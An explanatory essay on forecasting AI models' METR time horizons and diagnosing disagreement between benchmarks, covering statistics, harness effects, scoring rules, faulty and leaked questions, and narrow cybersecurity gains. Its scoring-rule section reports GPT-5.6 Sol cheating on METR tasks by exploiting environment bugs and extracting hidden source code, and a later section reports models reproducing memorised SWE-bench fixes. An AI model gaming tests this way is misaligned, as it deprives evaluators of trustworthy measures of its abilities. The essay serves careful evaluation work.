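METR's suite can't reliably measure 50% horizons above 16 hours, so the most ambitious predictions were nearly impossible to test, but the 80% horizons were still within range. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, well below the predicted 5.5 hours. Some readers took this as a sign that the model was a smaller advance than expected, but METR had tested an early version from February or March, while the AECI score was for the version that Anthropic launched on 7 April. The UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests.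 The consultant thinks a similar gap in software engineering is plausible, in which case METR's result neither confirms nor refutes the regression.

### How much error to attach

There are several ways to estimate the log SD of a horizon predicted from an index. The easiest is to convert the uncertainty in the index itself. Dividing the width of a 90% interval by 3.29 gives a standard deviation of about 1 ECI point for o3 and 2 for Gemini 3 Pro. At 5 points per doubling, each point equals 0.14 on the log scale, so uncertainty in the index adds roughly 0.13 to 0.29. Revisions to the AECI predictions moved them by 0.18 to 0.20 on the same scale.

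The scatter around the line is larger. With the spread of horizons assumed above, it is 0.35 for an R² of 0.92 and 0.48 for an R² of 0.85. It was 0.43 for the four models checked against the paper's formula.

The real forecasts did worse. The logarithm of the ratio of METR's result to the prediction was 0.62 for Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for Opus 4.6. The prediction of Mythos Preview's 80% horizon missed by a similar amount in the other direction (−0.57), though it was for a different version of the model. Two or three cases are too few to determine a standard deviation, and the prediction for Opus 4.6 involved a good deal of judgement. Still, these errors are a reason to choose a standard deviation towards the top of the range.

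A log SD of about 0.5 seems reasonable for a new frontier model. This gives a 95% range of a factor of 2.7 either way, so the December prediction of 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5 becomes a range of about 1 to 7 hours. If the index depends on only three or four scores, mostly from the developer, the range should be wider. It can be somewhat narrower if independent groups ran most of the tests and the forecaster has allowed for how the model's family usually performs relative to the line.

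This 0.5 already includes some of METR's own error, because the forecasters fitted their lines to METR's noisy estimates and tested their predictions against more of those estimates. Adding METR's full confidence interval to the 0.5 would count that error twice and make almost any headline result look unsurprising.

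## Placing the prediction inside the confidence interval

The forecaster placed his prediction of 190 to 210 minutes at around the 15th to 20th percentile of METR's interval. METR had published only its estimate of 289 minutes and the two ends of the interval, 109 and 1,225 minutes. Calculating a percentile from these numbers requires assuming a distribution. The forecaster assumed a log-normal one and acknowledged that this was an approximation.

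### From an interval to a percentile

A log-normal curve is an ordinary bell curve drawn on a logarithmic scale. It suits horizons because their errors multiply, and Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, describes taking logarithms as the usual practice for ratios such as relative risks. The two ends of the interval are enough to fit the curve:

centre = (ln 109 + ln 1,225) / 2 = 5.901, or about 365 minutes

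log SD = (ln 1,225 − ln 109) / 3.92 = 0.617

The natural logarithm of 200 is 5.298, which is 0.98 standard deviations below the centre. About 16% of a bell curve lies below that point, so 200 minutes is at the 16th percentile. The same calculation puts 190 minutes at the 14th percentile and 210 at the 18th, close to what the forecaster claimed.

But this curve is centred on 365 minutes, which puts METR's own estimate of 289 minutes at only the 35th percentile. An alternative is to keep 289 minutes as the median and give each side its own spread. The log SD is then ln(289/109)/1.96, or 0.50, below the estimate and ln(1,225/289)/1.96, or 0.74, above it.

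| Predicted or reported horizon | Percentile, one log-normal curve | Percentile, separate spreads around 289 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 156 minutes (Epoch AI's 2.6 hours) | 8th | 11th |
| 172 minutes (the Sonnet rate) | 11th | 15th |
| 190 minutes | 14th | 20th |
| 200 minutes | 16th | 23rd |
| 210 minutes | 18th | 26th |
| 289 minutes (METR's estimate) | 35th | 50th |

Neither shape is quite right. The first doesn't use the point estimate, while the second puts exactly half of the resampled results below it. In a suite with few hard tasks, resampled horizons can easily come out high, so their median may be above 289, but there's no particular reason for it to be 365.

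Using the bootstrap draws themselves would be better. These are the thousands of horizons that METR gets by refitting its curve to resampled tasks. An outsider can regenerate them from METR's public code and data, then count how many fall below 200 minutes. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it would reveal any clumps that a smooth curve hides, such as those that form when the horizon depends on whether one family of long tasks was drawn. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 draws, which gives a share of about 20% a counting error of only 0.4 percentage points.

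The ends of the interval also vary slightly between METR's publications. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) alone gives 110 to 1,268 minutes in one table and 104 to 1,285 in another, probably because each uses new random draws. This difference hardly matters, since 200 minutes stays at the 16th or 17th percentile of the log-normal curve. A change to the analysis can matter much more. If the regularisation correction in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lowered the whole Opus 4.5 curve by the maximum 20%, 200 minutes would move from the 16th percentile to the 27th.

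### What the percentile means

METR explains that the lower end of the interval means its code would produce a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes for 2.5% of randomly resampled task suites. Similarly, the percentile of 200 minutes means that METR's method would have given Opus 4.5 a horizon of 200 minutes or less for between a sixth and a quarter of the resampled suites.

This does not mean there is a 16% chance that the true horizon is below 200 minutes. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists the corresponding mistake about 95% intervals among 25 common misinterpretations. A particular interval either contains the true value or doesn't. The 95% is how often such intervals would contain the true value over many studies, if all the assumptions behind them were correct.

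To get a probability for the true horizon, a forecaster also needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value was before METR's result. The percentile would roughly equal the probability if the forecaster had considered every doubling equally plausible, so that a horizon between 10 and 20 hours seemed as likely as one between 2.5 and 5. Few people who had seen the model's other scores would have thought so. In a comment on Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who does some work with METR mentions building a Bayesian version of the time-horizon model. Such a model can give probabilities for the true value, though they depend on the prior.

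The percentile isn't the probability that the gap is due to chance, either. Greenland and colleagues call a similar reading of P values "completely backwards", because a P value is calculated assuming that only chance is operating, so it can't measure how likely that assumption is.

A prediction inside the interval is compatible with METR's data, but so are many others. The interval contains 120, 600 and 1,000 minutes, so forecasters with very different views of Opus 4.5 could all claim to be consistent with METR's result. The limits aren't sharp either, since a horizon of 105 minutes, just outside the interval, fits the data almost as well as one of 110 minutes, just inside it.

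A repeat of the test has less than a 95% chance of landing inside the original 95% interval, because the second result has an error of its own. Greenland and colleagues calculate that the chance is 83% for two independent studies of equal precision, even under ideal conditions. A new suite of tasks could therefore produce a horizon outside the old interval even if nothing went wrong.

### How strongly 289 minutes favours a jump

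A better way to weigh METR's result is to ask how much more probable it would be if the true horizon were 289 minutes than if it were 200. This is the likelihood ratio. If METR's error has a log SD of s,

likelihood ratio = e^(d²/2s²)

where d is ln(289/200), or 0.37. With s at 0.6, the ratio is about 1.2. Someone who had considered the two values equally likely should now give 289 minutes a probability of 55%.

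Even that ratio overstates the evidence for a jump, because it assumes a true value of exactly 289 minutes. That value fits the reading best, but nobody would have named it in advance. A forecaster who had expected a jump to somewhere between 4 and 10 hours should average the likelihood over that range, which lowers the ratio. The choice of log SD makes little difference, since the ratio is 1.3 with the spread below the estimate (0.50) and 1.1 with the spread above it (0.74).

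METR's result does only a little more to rule out lower values. It favours 289 minutes over 137, METR's figure for GPT-5, by 2.2 to 1, and over 114, the figure for Opus 4.1, by 3.3 to 1. So from this measurement alone, it would be hard to rule out that Opus 4.5 was no better than its predecessor, though hardly anyone believed this.

The result is therefore weak evidence for or against a jump. The forecaster's explanation is consistent with the interval, but his reasons for preferring 200 minutes had to come from the other benchmarks. If anything, METR's own result slightly supports the higher value.

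METR would have needed a log SD of about 0.15, a quarter of the actual figure, to favour 289 minutes over 200 by 20 to 1. Errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so reaching that figure would take roughly 16 times as many tasks. The added tasks would also have to be the right length, because, as *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out, the width of the interval depends mostly on task lengths at which the model succeeds about half the time. The December suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

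### Dividing the gap by its error

Finding the prediction's percentile in METR's interval treats the prediction as if it were exact. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, describe the standard way to compare two estimates that each have an error. For horizons, the calculation uses logarithms:

gap in standard errors = ln(reported horizon / predicted horizon) / √(s_m² + s_p²)

Here s_m and s_p are the log SDs of the measurement and the prediction. Their squares add because the two errors are independent. By convention, a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors counts as a disagreement, because chance would rarely produce one that large.

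For the Sonnet-rate prediction of 172 minutes, the numerator is ln(289/172), or 0.52. The denominator depends on how much error the prediction shares with the measurement, since both come from METR's tasks. If the two errors have correlation r, one subtracts 2r × s_m × s_p under the square root.

| Assumption about the errors | Combined log SD | Gap in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four Claude horizons have independent errors | 0.97 | 0.5 |
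| Their errors have a correlation of 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| All the error from task selection cancels, leaving luck in the attempts | 0.30 | 1.7 |

The last row uses the variation between METR's two runs of the same Claude models, so it is based on only three pairs. Opus 4.5 looks more unusual the more error the models share, but the gap doesn't reach 1.96 in any row.

When a prediction comes from a composite index, its log SD of about 0.5 can serve as the whole denominator, because it already includes some of METR's error. Epoch AI's prediction of 2.6 hours is then 1.2 standard errors below METR's result, and the 214 minutes predicted from earlier Claude models is 0.6 below it. These gaps may be slightly too small, because the miss on Opus 4.5 was one of the reasons for choosing a log SD as large as 0.5.

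A finding of "compatible" deserves little credit here because it was nearly guaranteed. Even if we treat the prediction as exact, a measurement with a log SD of 0.6 would be compatible with any prediction down to 89 minutes. METR's figure for Opus 4, released six months earlier, was 86 minutes, so a forecaster would have had to predict almost no progress in half a year to clearly disagree with the measurement.

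### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Two models can be distinguishable even if their intervals on METR's chart overlap, although people commonly assume otherwise. That assumption is wrong even for unrelated measurements. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives a P value of 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

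The shortcut is worse when both models attempted the same tasks, because the same random draw of tasks affects both scores. Kwa and colleagues describe the errors as "highly correlated between models", since tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI models.

The table applies the gap formula to Opus 4.5 and three other models, using the intervals in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The other three models' intervals all overlap with Opus 4.5's interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes.

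| Model | 50% horizon in minutes (interval) | Gap to Opus 4.5, independent errors | Gap to Opus 4.5, correlation of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 1.7 standard errors | 2.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (59–252) | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 (81–411) | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration, since METR hasn't published one for these models. For Opus 4, any correlation above about 0.26 takes the gap past 1.96, so the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 is fairly secure despite the overlap. The lead over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which made Opus 4.5 a record-holder, isn't secure. These tests also check whether Opus 4.5 is better than another model, but the forecaster accepted that it had improved on Opus 4 and questioned only the size of the improvement.

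*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends calculating a separate error for each pair of models, because using one error bar per model loses information. The difference between two models' scores can be very precise if they pass and fail the same tasks, but may not be if they are good at different things, even when every model's own confidence interval is equally wide.

### Trimming the upper end

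When METR announced the result, it said it didn't think the upper limit of 20 hours 25 minutes reflected what Opus 4.5 could do. The suite had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit. METR would have been surprised if further investigation had shown a horizon above 20 hours. It based this on its experience of using the model, the model's performance on particular tasks, including some outside the suite, and the model's scores on other benchmarks.

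This is a judgement about the true horizon, based on evidence that the bootstrap doesn't use. It doesn't change how often resampled tasks would give a high result, but a forecaster who uses the curve as a rough guide to what to believe can reasonably cut off the top. Cutting at 20 hours makes almost no difference, because less than 3% of either curve lies above it. A forecaster who is also confident that the horizon is below 10 hours would remove a sixth to a fifth of the curve, which would move 200 minutes from the 16th percentile to the 21st, or from the 23rd to the 27th, depending on the curve.

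METR's reasons included benchmark scores, which the consistency check also uses. If a forecaster lowers the top of the interval because Opus 4.5's other scores were ordinary, then compares the narrowed interval with a prediction made from those scores, the scores are counted twice and the agreement looks stronger than it is.

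## Finding out why one benchmark disagrees with the rest

Chance could explain how far each prediction for Opus 4.5 was from METR's figure. Other headline results differ much more from the model's other scores, and even a modest gap can have an identifiable cause. The easiest checks should come first. Published documentation often shows which version of the model each group ran, on which questions and with which harness. If task-by-task results are available, an outsider can also change the scoring rule or leave out tasks and see how much the headline score changes. Auditing the questions takes longer because it requires experts, and confirming that a model has improved only in a narrow area may require tests that don't exist yet.

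The comparison scores need the same scrutiny. When one score is far above the others, the others may be too low.

### The harness

On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives results for two harnesses on the same set of games.

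The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the earlier part of long conversations, which is called compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

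| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. With reasoning effort at "none", Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. On the Standard harness, Astra scored lower at "low" effort than at "none". Perhaps a little reasoning doesn't help when the model can't keep it, or perhaps scores vary a lot between runs.

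TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's improvement on the same harness was therefore large, at about 55 points, but smaller than the 92 points the headlines implied.

OpenAI had already found the harness effect in July, when it checked a score that looked too low against the model's other results. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so its poor result on ARC-AGI-3's simple puzzles was odd. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff read the model's attempts and found that the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action. Sol therefore had to work out each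 game afresh at every turn. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output.

Separating a new model's gain from a new harness's requires running both the old and new models on both harnesses, with the same tasks. For Astra and Sol, three of those four results exist on the same games. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol is only a rough substitute for the fourth, because it comes from the public games and OpenAI's own version of the harness.

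Both Astra scores are valid. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and the Provider Adapter as a test of what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends the second kind of test because it is closer to how people use its products, though OpenAI also benefits from the higher score. A forecaster can use either score, as long as the older models' scores come from the same harness.

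The choice of harness explains little of the disagreement for Opus 4.5. METR measured time horizons of 289 and 270 minutes with its two harnesses. METR has also tried Claude Code and Codex, the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers, and found no significant difference from its own.

### A developer's run and an independent one

A gap between two scores can have several causes, as an older case shows. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it claimed a score of 25% on FrontierMath (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model the following April. The model scored about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*.

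Chance in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the 15-point gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. If both sets were random draws from the same pool, the standard errors would be 3.2 and 1.8 points, and the gap would be about four times the standard error of the difference. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing time, or a different subset of problems. The released o3 also may not have been the same model that OpenAI tested in December.

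OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's measurement, but the higher score became famous through the announcement. A forecaster should look for every score the developer published and the conditions attached to each. Selective reporting, which worried the forecaster who predicted Opus 4.6's horizon in February 2026, is harder to spot when the developer omits weak results altogether.

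There was also reason to suspect a leak. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but not to a hold-out set. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that Epoch AI didn't explain this access when it announced the partnership. But the gap between 25% and 10% is weak evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, because a model that had learned them would probably have kept much of its advantage in Epoch AI's test, at least on the older problems. A more informative test would compare the released model's accuracy on the problems OpenAI had access to with its accuracy on equally hard hold-out problems.

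When a developer and an outside group disagree, the most useful next step is to change one condition at a time. For example, running the released model on both sets of problems would show how much of the o3 gap came from the questions. If the computing budget changed too, its effect couldn't be separated from that of the questions.

### The scoring rule

In June 2026, METR (2026) obtained three very different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from a single set of attempts. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

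| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest. Each interval accounts for random variation in tasks and attempts under one scoring rule, but not for uncertainty about which rule to use, so a figure of 71 hours can lie far outside an interval of 5 to 40 hours.

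Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, which is too harsh if it could have but took a shortcut. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to working it out. Discarding the attempt left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the upper limit rises to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. On the logarithmic scale, the error is about three times as large as under the usual rule.

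METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR used this black-box consistency check to support the safety judgement that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

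The check has two weaknesses here. First, the comparison scores came from the company whose model METR was evaluating. A confidentiality agreement also gave that company the right to review METR's post, although METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. Second, a model that cheats on METR's tasks may also cheat on other tests, whose operators may not have looked for cheating as carefully. The scores would then agree partly because the model cheated on several of the tests.

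The best remedy is to fix the bugs in the affected tasks, state their rules more clearly and run them again. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a new run could produce some honest attempts. Until then, a forecaster should apply the same rule for scoring cheating to every model in a comparison and also report the result under other rules. Even a uniform rule can distort a trend, because counting cheating as failure lowers the score most for the model that cheats most.

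### A few tasks that carry the result

Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all of METR's tasks, but only 7 hours 11 minutes on the tasks that METR keeps private. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%, and sometimes raises it. The public tasks include 1 of the suite's 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 tasks in HCAST (a collection of mostly longer software tasks), and all five tasks in RE-Bench (a set of machine-learning research problems).

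METR compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the six public tasks where the older model hadn't succeeded every time.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: chat model and reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: coding contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: fix embedding | 50% | 100% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
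| HCAST: local research | 0% | 0% |

The four RE-Bench tasks account for almost the whole difference. A sudden improvement on public tasks can also come from training on them, so METR asked Anthropic, which replied that it hadn't trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. RE-Bench tasks reward optimisation, which means repeatedly improving a measurable result, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other optimisation tasks in Anthropic's model card. METR therefore thinks the scores appear legitimate and suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

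That reading seems right, although the evidence varies in quality. Anthropic's denial is a company's statement about its own product, and a simple memory test could miss training on very similar problems. The results on other optimisation tasks are more persuasive because leaked RE-Bench solutions wouldn't directly explain them.

A legitimate score can still give a misleading horizon. If Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation, and several of the suite's few long tasks involve optimisation, then 12 hours overstates the model's horizon on other kinds of software work. The result would reflect both a narrow gain in the model's ability and a lucky choice of tasks. Testing the model on new optimisation tasks would show whether the skill is real, and testing it on other kinds of long tasks would show how far the skill extends.

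Anyone can run a version of METR's test on published data by leaving out each family of tasks in turn and refitting the curve. The test needs to cover every family and every model, because removing only the tasks on which a record-setting model did well will always lower the record.

#### Opus 4.5's missing middle

Opus 4.5's horizon also depends on an odd pattern in its results. Participants in the December discussion noticed that the model succeeded more often on 4-to-16-hour tasks than on 2-to-4-hour ones. METR's fitted curve gives quite different success rates at the middle of each range.

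| Task length | Success predicted by the curve | Observed success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 58% | About 25% |
| 4–16 hours | 43% | About 50% |
| 16–32 hours | 29% | 0% |

So the curve overstates Opus 4.5's success on tasks just below its horizon and slightly understates it on those above. The 289-minute figure balances these two groups of tasks, and could change a lot in either direction if METR replaced a few tasks in either group. This problem is separate from the effect that failures on trivial tasks have on the curve fit.

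One participant noted that Sonnet 4.5 had also done better on 8-to-16-hour tasks than on 2-to-4-hour ones, whereas the success rates of most OpenAI models fell roughly steadily as tasks got longer. All of these models attempted the same tasks, so wrong length estimates can't be the whole explanation. Claude models may have been relatively weak at the cybersecurity problems that dominate the 2-to-4-hour group. Another participant hinted at a safety reason for such a weakness, since both attackers and defenders can use cybersecurity skills.

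A forecaster could test this by separating cybersecurity tasks from the rest and comparing models within each type. If the dip disappeared, the cause would be the mix of tasks. If it remained, the more likely explanation would be chance, or that the time a task takes humans is a poor measure of its difficulty for these models.

### Faulty and leaked questions

The forecaster who checked Opus 4.5 used SWE-bench as one comparison and found the model almost exactly on schedule. Two months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave reasons to doubt that comparison. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the questions.

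OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing those that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. This isn't the error rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed.

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. They required details that the description didn't specify, such as a function with a particular name, and rejected other correct solutions.
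- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for features that the description didn't mention, for example because the original programmer had fixed three faults at once and the task described only one.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

By these figures, about 82 of the 500 problems are nearly impossible to solve from the description alone. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. Opus 4.5 scored 77% in Epoch AI's test. If all the problems it solved were sound, it had already solved 92% of the sound ones, so there was little room for a jump to show in its score. Being "on target" was therefore weaker evidence against METR's result than it appeared in December.

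Leaked solutions, by contrast, raise scores. SWE-bench takes its problems from public software projects, and AI developers also train models on code from those projects. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that this parameter had appeared in a particular version of the software. A faulty test can thus reward a model for remembering the original fix, since a model that hasn't seen the fix has no way to guess the missing detail.

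OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or fixes. Opus 4.5 reproduced one code change and the exact comment beside it. These examples show that leaks had occurred, but not how many points any model gained from them. If an older and a newer model have memorized the same fixes, part of the effect on their scores cancels out when a forecaster compares them.

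OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which is built in a similar way. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* concludes that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

This audit began with an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this second review put the total at 249, or 34.1%. There were four main kinds of fault:

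- tests that insist on unstated details
- descriptions that omit requirements
- descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour
- tests that check too little, so that incomplete work passes

Too little checking raises scores, while the other faults mostly lower them. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. In about another 25%, a correct solution would often fail, so a model that hadn't seen the answers might be expected to score roughly 75%, but the best score was 80.3%. A score above the apparent ceiling is a good reason to read the successful attempts, though it doesn't prove that models had seen the answers, because some of the broken tasks are probably difficult rather than impossible. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark.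 It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It competes on these benchmarks and may prefer some to others, but its first audit found leaks in its own model as well as its rivals'. Both audits show that a score used for comparison can be too low for a strong model and too high for one that has memorized parts of the benchmark. Faulty questions also matter more as models improve. They hardly affect the ranking of models that score 30%, but they can decide the ranking of models that score 80%.

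### When the gain is real but narrow

If a gap remains after a forecaster has ruled out these faults, it may reflect a narrow gain rather than chance, since either would leave the other scores near trend.

Cybersecurity provided an example in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

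AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete a long series of connected steps. One range represents a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes the first complete runs. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second range, which represents an industrial control system.

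A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the company network in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure these success rates precisely. If two equally good versions of a model made 10 attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, their successes would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on the industrial range is better evidence that it had improved, because no model had completed that range before.

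AISI says it can't yet tell whether the two models are an isolated break from the old trend or part of a faster one. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few people have attempted them under timed conditions. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, so the suite can't measure the upper limit of their abilities. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

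Mythos's progress looked much less dramatic on the ECI, a composite measure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, citing a graph by Naam, argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was "not actually far off trend" on that index. He thought Mythos was very good at coding relative to its predecessors, but not clearly a step towards general intelligence. He also thought recent techniques probably work best in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can formally check an answer.

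Marcus and AISI can both be right. Suppose cybersecurity tests supply a tenth of the evidence for a model's ECI, and the model is ten points better at them than at everything else. Those ten points would correspond to a fourfold longer horizon in cybersecurity, by the rule of five points per doubling. But they would raise the model's overall index by only about one point, which is within the error for most models. If the index contained no cybersecurity tests, the improvement might not affect it at all.

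A forecaster who used the ECI to predict AISI's results would find them far higher than predicted, and might wrongly dismiss them as luck. To test for a jump in one field, the forecaster needs other measures of the same ability. The ranges are useful because they require much longer sequences of steps than AISI's separate tasks, and performance on them improved too. The ranges and the tasks aren't fully independent, since the same institute built and ran both.

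GPT-5.5, a model from another company, also beat the trend at about the same time. This makes it less likely that Mythos Preview beat it because of a lucky set of runs or training data that happened to resemble AISI's tasks, since the same accident would have had to happen twice. The two developers could instead have made similar technical advances or put similar effort into the same commercially valuable skills, and in either case the gain would be real.

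GPT-5.5's result makes it more likely that the gain was real, but a second model can't rule out every fault in the test. If AISI overestimated how long its six longest tasks take people, both models' horizons would be too long. Two models are also too few to establish a new rate of growth.

By contrast, OpenAI's o1-preview improved on mathematics, science and programming together. Released in September 2024, it was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Its gain therefore appeared in the composite index as well as on individual benchmarks, which favoured a general improvement in ability as the explanation. However, the index included many reasoning tests, which could have made the gain look broader than it was.

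### From pattern to next test

Several of these patterns can occur together, as they did with Opus 4.6, so the middle column of the table gives only the first cause to investigate.

| Observed pattern | Likeliest cause | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model's score changes greatly with the software around it | Harness | Run an old and a new model on both harnesses, with the same tasks |
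| The developer's score is far above an independent one | A different model version, computing budget or question set | Re-run the released model, changing one condition at a time |
| The result depends on how evaluators count disputed attempts | Scoring rule | Fix the loopholes, clarify the instructions and repeat the affected tasks |
| Leaving out one family of tasks moves the result a long way | Too few informative tasks | Leave out every family in turn for every model, then add new tasks |
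| A model does much better on public tasks than on private ones | Leaked answers, or luck with a few tasks | Check what the model remembers, and write similar tasks that stay private |
| Leading models' scores level off below 100% while their other scores keep rising | Faulty questions in the levelling benchmark | Have experts audit the questions that strong models fail |
| A model solves tasks that seem impossible as written | Leaked answers or weak tests | Read the successful attempts |
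| Several tests of one ability are high, the composite index is near trend, and a second developer's model shows the same gain | Narrow gain | Use harder tests of that ability from another group |
| Nearly all tests are high, including unrelated ones | Broad gain | Check benchmarks outside the developer's likely training priorities |
| One test is high, close relatives are near trend, and the other checks find no fault | Chance | Repeat the measurement with new tasks of the same kind |

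## Revising a forecast after one surprising result

If nobody finds a fault in a headline result, it could still reflect either chance or a real gain. The usual way to settle on a forecast is shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards what other evidence predicts, by an amount that depends on how noisy each is. For example, if other evidence predicted 200 minutes for Opus 4.5 and METR measured 289, the revised estimate would fall between the two, because neither number is exact.

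### Weighing the prediction against the measurement

Shrinkage takes a weighted average on a logarithmic scale, and the more precise number gets more weight. If s_p is the log SD of the prediction and s_m that of the measurement,

weight on the measurement = s_p² / (s_p² + s_m²)

estimate = prediction × (measurement / prediction)^weight

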